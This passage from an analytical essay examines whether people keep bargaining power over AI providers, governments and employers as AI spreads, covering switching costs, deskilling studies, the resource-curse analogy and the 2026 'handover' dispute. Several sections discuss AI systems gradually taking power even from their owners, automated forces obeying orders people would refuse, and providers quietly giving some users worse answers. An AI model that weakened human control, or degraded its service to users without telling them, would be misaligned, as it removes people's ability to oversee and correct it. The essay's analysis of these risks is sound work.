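He does not want companies to release everything. He proposes a "research commons", in which scientists from many institutions would share large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He admits its budget could not match those of the largest companies, but hopes having less money would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

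### How far the reply succeeds

Konwinski's comparison with aviation leaves out the fact that nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. After a crash, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type while engineers look for the fault. This difference matters a great deal because learning from mistakes works well when people can undo them, and AISI describes the risk from releasing a highly capable model's files as irreversible.

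This is a good argument against publishing the most dangerous models, but it doesn't justify denying independent researchers access to them. Scientists could study a model on a secure computer without being able to copy it, so Konwinski's commons could coexist with tight limits on public release. Someone would still have to choose the scientists, and the choice would be more credible if neither the provider nor the White House made it alone.

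Barak's examples show that governments can overreact to a real threat, but they don't show that every restriction is an overreaction. He judges restrictions by whether they work, and by that test, giving defenders a few months' head start is better than a long ban on models that foreign companies will soon match. The June withdrawal did badly because it lasted only 19 days, which gave defenders little extra time, and because it took the models away from defenders as well as attackers.

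Conner's proposal would answer part of Barak's objection. Congress could let a president restrict a model temporarily, but require the government to disclose the decision, allow the company to challenge it in court and perhaps let Congress overrule it. Those checks would apply only to the government, so a provider that decided on its own to refuse a customer, or to give them worse answers, would not have to explain itself to a court or anyone else.

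## Does greater ability give people a hold over those who supply AI?

An AI provider has to listen to a customer only if it would lose something by refusing. In Emerson's account, people gain power when others need them more, which doesn't always happen when they become more able. A plumber who learns to work twice as fast can ask for better terms if nobody else in town can do the same. But if AI makes every plumber twice as fast, customers need each one less than before, and all the plumbers need the AI.

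People still have some hold over an AI provider if they can switch to another or manage without AI. They may also have an indirect hold through employers, which buy AI, and governments, which can regulate it, as long as these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

### Moving to another provider

A threat to leave is more credible when leaving is cheap. Suppose two providers sell equally good models for $1,000 a month. A firm has built its software around one, and adapting the software to the other and testing the results would cost $6,000. If the firm plans a year ahead, its provider can charge up to $500 a month more before switching would save the firm money. A firm that had already tested both models on the same work could switch at once, so its provider could charge hardly anything extra.

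*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found that some models attracted little use even though many hosts offered them. The likely reasons include the burden of switching models and the testing that customers had already done on another model.

Large firms seem to be avoiding reliance on a single AI supplier. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports a survey in which 81 per cent of chief information officers were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. The survey covered only 100 executives, and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that ran it, owns part of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. But Okta, which sells login software, also found that most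 of its business customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026.

The executives in the survey expected OpenAI to receive 53 per cent of spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic 18 per cent. Anthropic's total revenue overtook OpenAI's that year, so businesses may have moved to Anthropic faster than the executives predicted.

A firm can use several models without being able to readily replace any of them. If it uses one for customer service and another for programming, it would still have to test a substitute before dropping either. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can reach many companies' models, used several models at once. Fradkin takes this as a sign that the models have different strengths, which could let providers keep some power over prices.

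AI agents could adapt a firm's software to another AI provider and run the tests, making it cheaper to switch. This is one way greater ability would directly weaken a provider's hold.

An individual can change chatbots more easily than a firm can, but ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, so OpenAI would hardly notice one person leaving. To influence an AI company, users have to leave in large numbers or be people whose opinion the company values. The researchers who got Anthropic to reverse its policy of giving some users worse answers were probably people whose opinion it valued.

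### Working without AI

Being able to switch providers protects people if one raises its prices, but not if they all do. People would then need to know how well they could work without AI, and experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

Two trials found losses, one by Bastani and colleagues among Turkish school pupils and one by Shen and Tamkin among software developers.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI for this, and nobody could use it in the tests that followed. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher straight afterwards (0.27 SD), and about three quarters of that gain remained a week later.

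Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of good professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, and others practised alone or not at all. The AI group typed much less during practice but later wrote better letters without help.

| Who had used AI | Later test without AI | Result compared with people who had worked without AI |
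|---|---|---|
| Turkish school pupils | Maths exam | 17% lower |
| Software developers | Test on the new library | 17% lower |
| American undergraduates | Knowledge test a week later | 5.1 percentage points higher |
| People practising cover letters | New letter a day later | 0.41 SD higher |

The results probably differ because AI can either do the work that teaches a skill or show people how to do it well. In another of Lira and colleagues' experiments, people who only looked at a letter the AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with the tool. Contractor and Reyes found that, among students who used AI, about half mainly asked it to explain things, and these students kept their gains on the knowledge test. About a third mainly had it write for them, and their essays were better only while they had it. Students chose how to use AI, though, so the two groups may have differed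 in other ways.

The cover-letter result may be weaker than it looks. Graders marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people could score well by imitating its style. Other raters chose which of two applicants they would rather interview. They picked letters from the AI group 54 per cent of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50 per cent of the time.

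These tests all came too soon after the training to show what years of AI use would do. Contractor and Reyes cite signs that experienced doctors who examine the gut with a camera lost some skill after using AI routinely. Contractor and Reyes also found that students with better grades tended to gain more from AI, so AI may widen gaps in what people can do alone. Lira and colleagues found no such difference between stronger and weaker writers.

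Even people who learn from AI can come to depend on it more. Less educated Argentines improved far more when using AI than they did on later questions without it, so they would lose most of that improvement if they lost access to AI.

Keeping a skill also protects people less if everyone else uses AI. Suppose a translator can do 10 pages a day alone and 30 with AI. Before AI, the translator earned £20 a page, or £200 a day. Once all translators use AI, the price falls to £8 a page. The translator now makes £240 a day with AI but only £80 without it, even though they translate as well as before.

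### When governments and companies stop needing people

Someone still has to want the translator's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could leave most people with nothing that governments or companies need. Drago and Laine think these institutions look after people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in charge, for example by voting them out.

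They expect AI to weaken the first reason in stages. Companies would stop hiring juniors, as some American firms may already be doing, and then AI would replace more senior staff, perhaps up to the chief executive. Money would also become more powerful. An investor today has to find a talented founder, who may refuse the offer. If AI could do the founder's work, the investor could run as many copies as they could pay for. People who start without money would lose their main way of gaining influence.

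Governments would then earn more from taxing AI companies than from taxing workers. Suppose a school costs £5 million a year and raises its former pupils' earnings enough to bring in £8 million in tax, so the government gains £3 million. If AI takes over most of the work and the extra tax falls to £1 million, the government loses £4 million. The government might still fund the school because voters want it or because education is good in itself, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

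Drago and Laine compare this with states that rely on revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxing their people. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. About a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's government revenue comes from mining, and almost three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day.

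Resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar natural resource income per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. To explain the difference, Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers spend on the public when they think their survival depends on it. A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still build hospitals for fear of a revolt.

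AI could remove that fear too. Oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, but Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace many of them. Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine don't think this future is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that complements people's work, and stronger democratic institutions before people lose their economic value.

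### Losing influence without a takeover

Drago and Laine mostly expect power to go to the people and companies that control AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of it could pass to AI systems, so that even the owners lose control. This could happen without any AI deceiving anyone or seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments mostly serve people, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that economies and governments can't run without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

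Competition then pushes people out, because a company that insists on human decisions loses to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that insists on them falls behind its rivals. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

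The same happens to the state. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they begin. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want to protect jobs, for example, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of their money on changing the law and public opinion.

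In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or a state income but can no longer change much. In the worst version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

### Why votes and laws might be enough

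One reply is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. Retired people produce little, yet politicians compete for their support and governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. Property rights and court judgments don't depend on how productive someone is either.

This shows that people can keep power after they stop working, but not that a whole population could. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers expect to retire. Voters and courts also depend on officials, judges and soldiers to carry out their decisions. If AI did those jobs, a president who lost an election and refused to leave would need fewer people's cooperation. Votes would then protect people only if the AI obeyed the law even when the president told it not to.

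Some oil-rich countries have also stayed democratic. Norway was a stable democracy with an efficient, largely honest civil service before it found oil, and its public oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Using better data on government revenue, Prichard, Salardi and Segal also found support for a political resource curse (*ICTD Research In Brief 12*).

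This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic, including the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, because it shows that a democracy can share out a windfall. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

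The forecasts also assume uninterrupted technical progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very serious risk, and says AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, argue that policy choices, not technology, make workers weak. These include choices that let unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. They want better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and low unemployment, which makes workers harder to replace. They also say new jobs elsewhere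 can more than make up for those lost to technology, as long as total spending in the economy holds up. The institute repeated this position in May 2026.

Their argument fits the present better than the future that Drago and Laine describe. American employment is still growing, so employers need people, and the law affects how much workers can get in return. A union can win higher pay if a strike would stop production, but not if AI could take over the strikers' jobs the same day, even if the law made it easy to join a union.

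### Whether workers will act together

Workers who could stop production might still fail to organise. In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, the political economist Carlos Felipe Balcázar argues that AI divides them into winners and losers. Balcázar gives the example of an American factory where an assembler earns about 70 per cent as much as a machine specialist. Automation threatens the assembler, who has good reason to strike. The specialist becomes more productive and would lose more pay during a strike. Unions also tend to narrow pay gaps, which gives the specialist another reason not to take part.

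Balcázar contrasts this with the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816. The machines took away the value of their skills all at once, which united them. They still lost, because the government sent soldiers against them.

*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) supports the argument with American data from 2004 to 2014, finding that union membership fell where companies adopted more robots. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, points to another cause. Regions more exposed to robots also lost union members, but mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. Within the industries that robots affected most, the study found no clear fall in the share of workers who belonged to a union. If division were the main cause,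 we would expect that share to have fallen.

Both studies concern factory robots, and AI assistants may affect solidarity differently. If AI makes workers in the same occupation more equal in ability, their interests become more alike and they may find it easier to organise, as the Luddites did. If it widens the differences between them, Balcázar's argument applies. But more equal ability would also make each worker easier to replace, so a more united workforce could still have less bargaining power.

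### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand important decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew of discussions inside the company.

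The case for letting AI make decisions starts from safety. If driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, people should drive less. If AI became better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, more people would die if it were not allowed to decide. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

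Rivals objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think AI control is inevitable rather than good.

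Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even when AI only completes tasks, he thought it might be right to slow or stop it if it threatened severe job losses or built its successors without enough human supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

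Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

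Amodei's denial did not satisfy some critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting a handover and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, criticises the whole industry. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but have no better plan for living with superintelligence. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence.

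In public, both sides say that people should govern and that AI should do more of the work. They disagree partly about whether Amodei means it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a problem for both sides, because much of governing consists of tasks, such as assessing a benefit claim, drafting a regulation or planning a police patrol, and every company in the dispute sells AI that takes over tasks. A government could hand these over one at a time, each for a good reason, without ever deciding that AI should rule.

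### Signs that bargaining power is falling

Customers would be losing their hold on providers if moving a working system from one model to another took longer and cost more each year. Surveys should therefore ask whether a firm has a tested substitute for the model it uses in each important task, not only how many models it uses. Employers could also compare how well people work with AI and how well the same people work during outages. If the difference kept growing, those people would have more to lose from a price rise.

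The clearest sign that workers were losing their hold would be strikes that no longer interrupted production. A steady fall in labour's share of national income, to well below the roughly 60 per cent at which it has stayed for a century in the United States, would show that production depended less on people's work.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent from oil. If rich countries came to rely more on taxes from AI companies, as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, their governments would depend less on their people's work.

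The change in revenue alone would not prove that people had lost power. We would also need to see whether governments then cut spending on schools and healthcare that they could easily afford, made it harder to vote or protest, or replaced soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. If voters could still stop governments from doing these things, Drago and Laine would have been right about the revenue but wrong about its effect on people's power.
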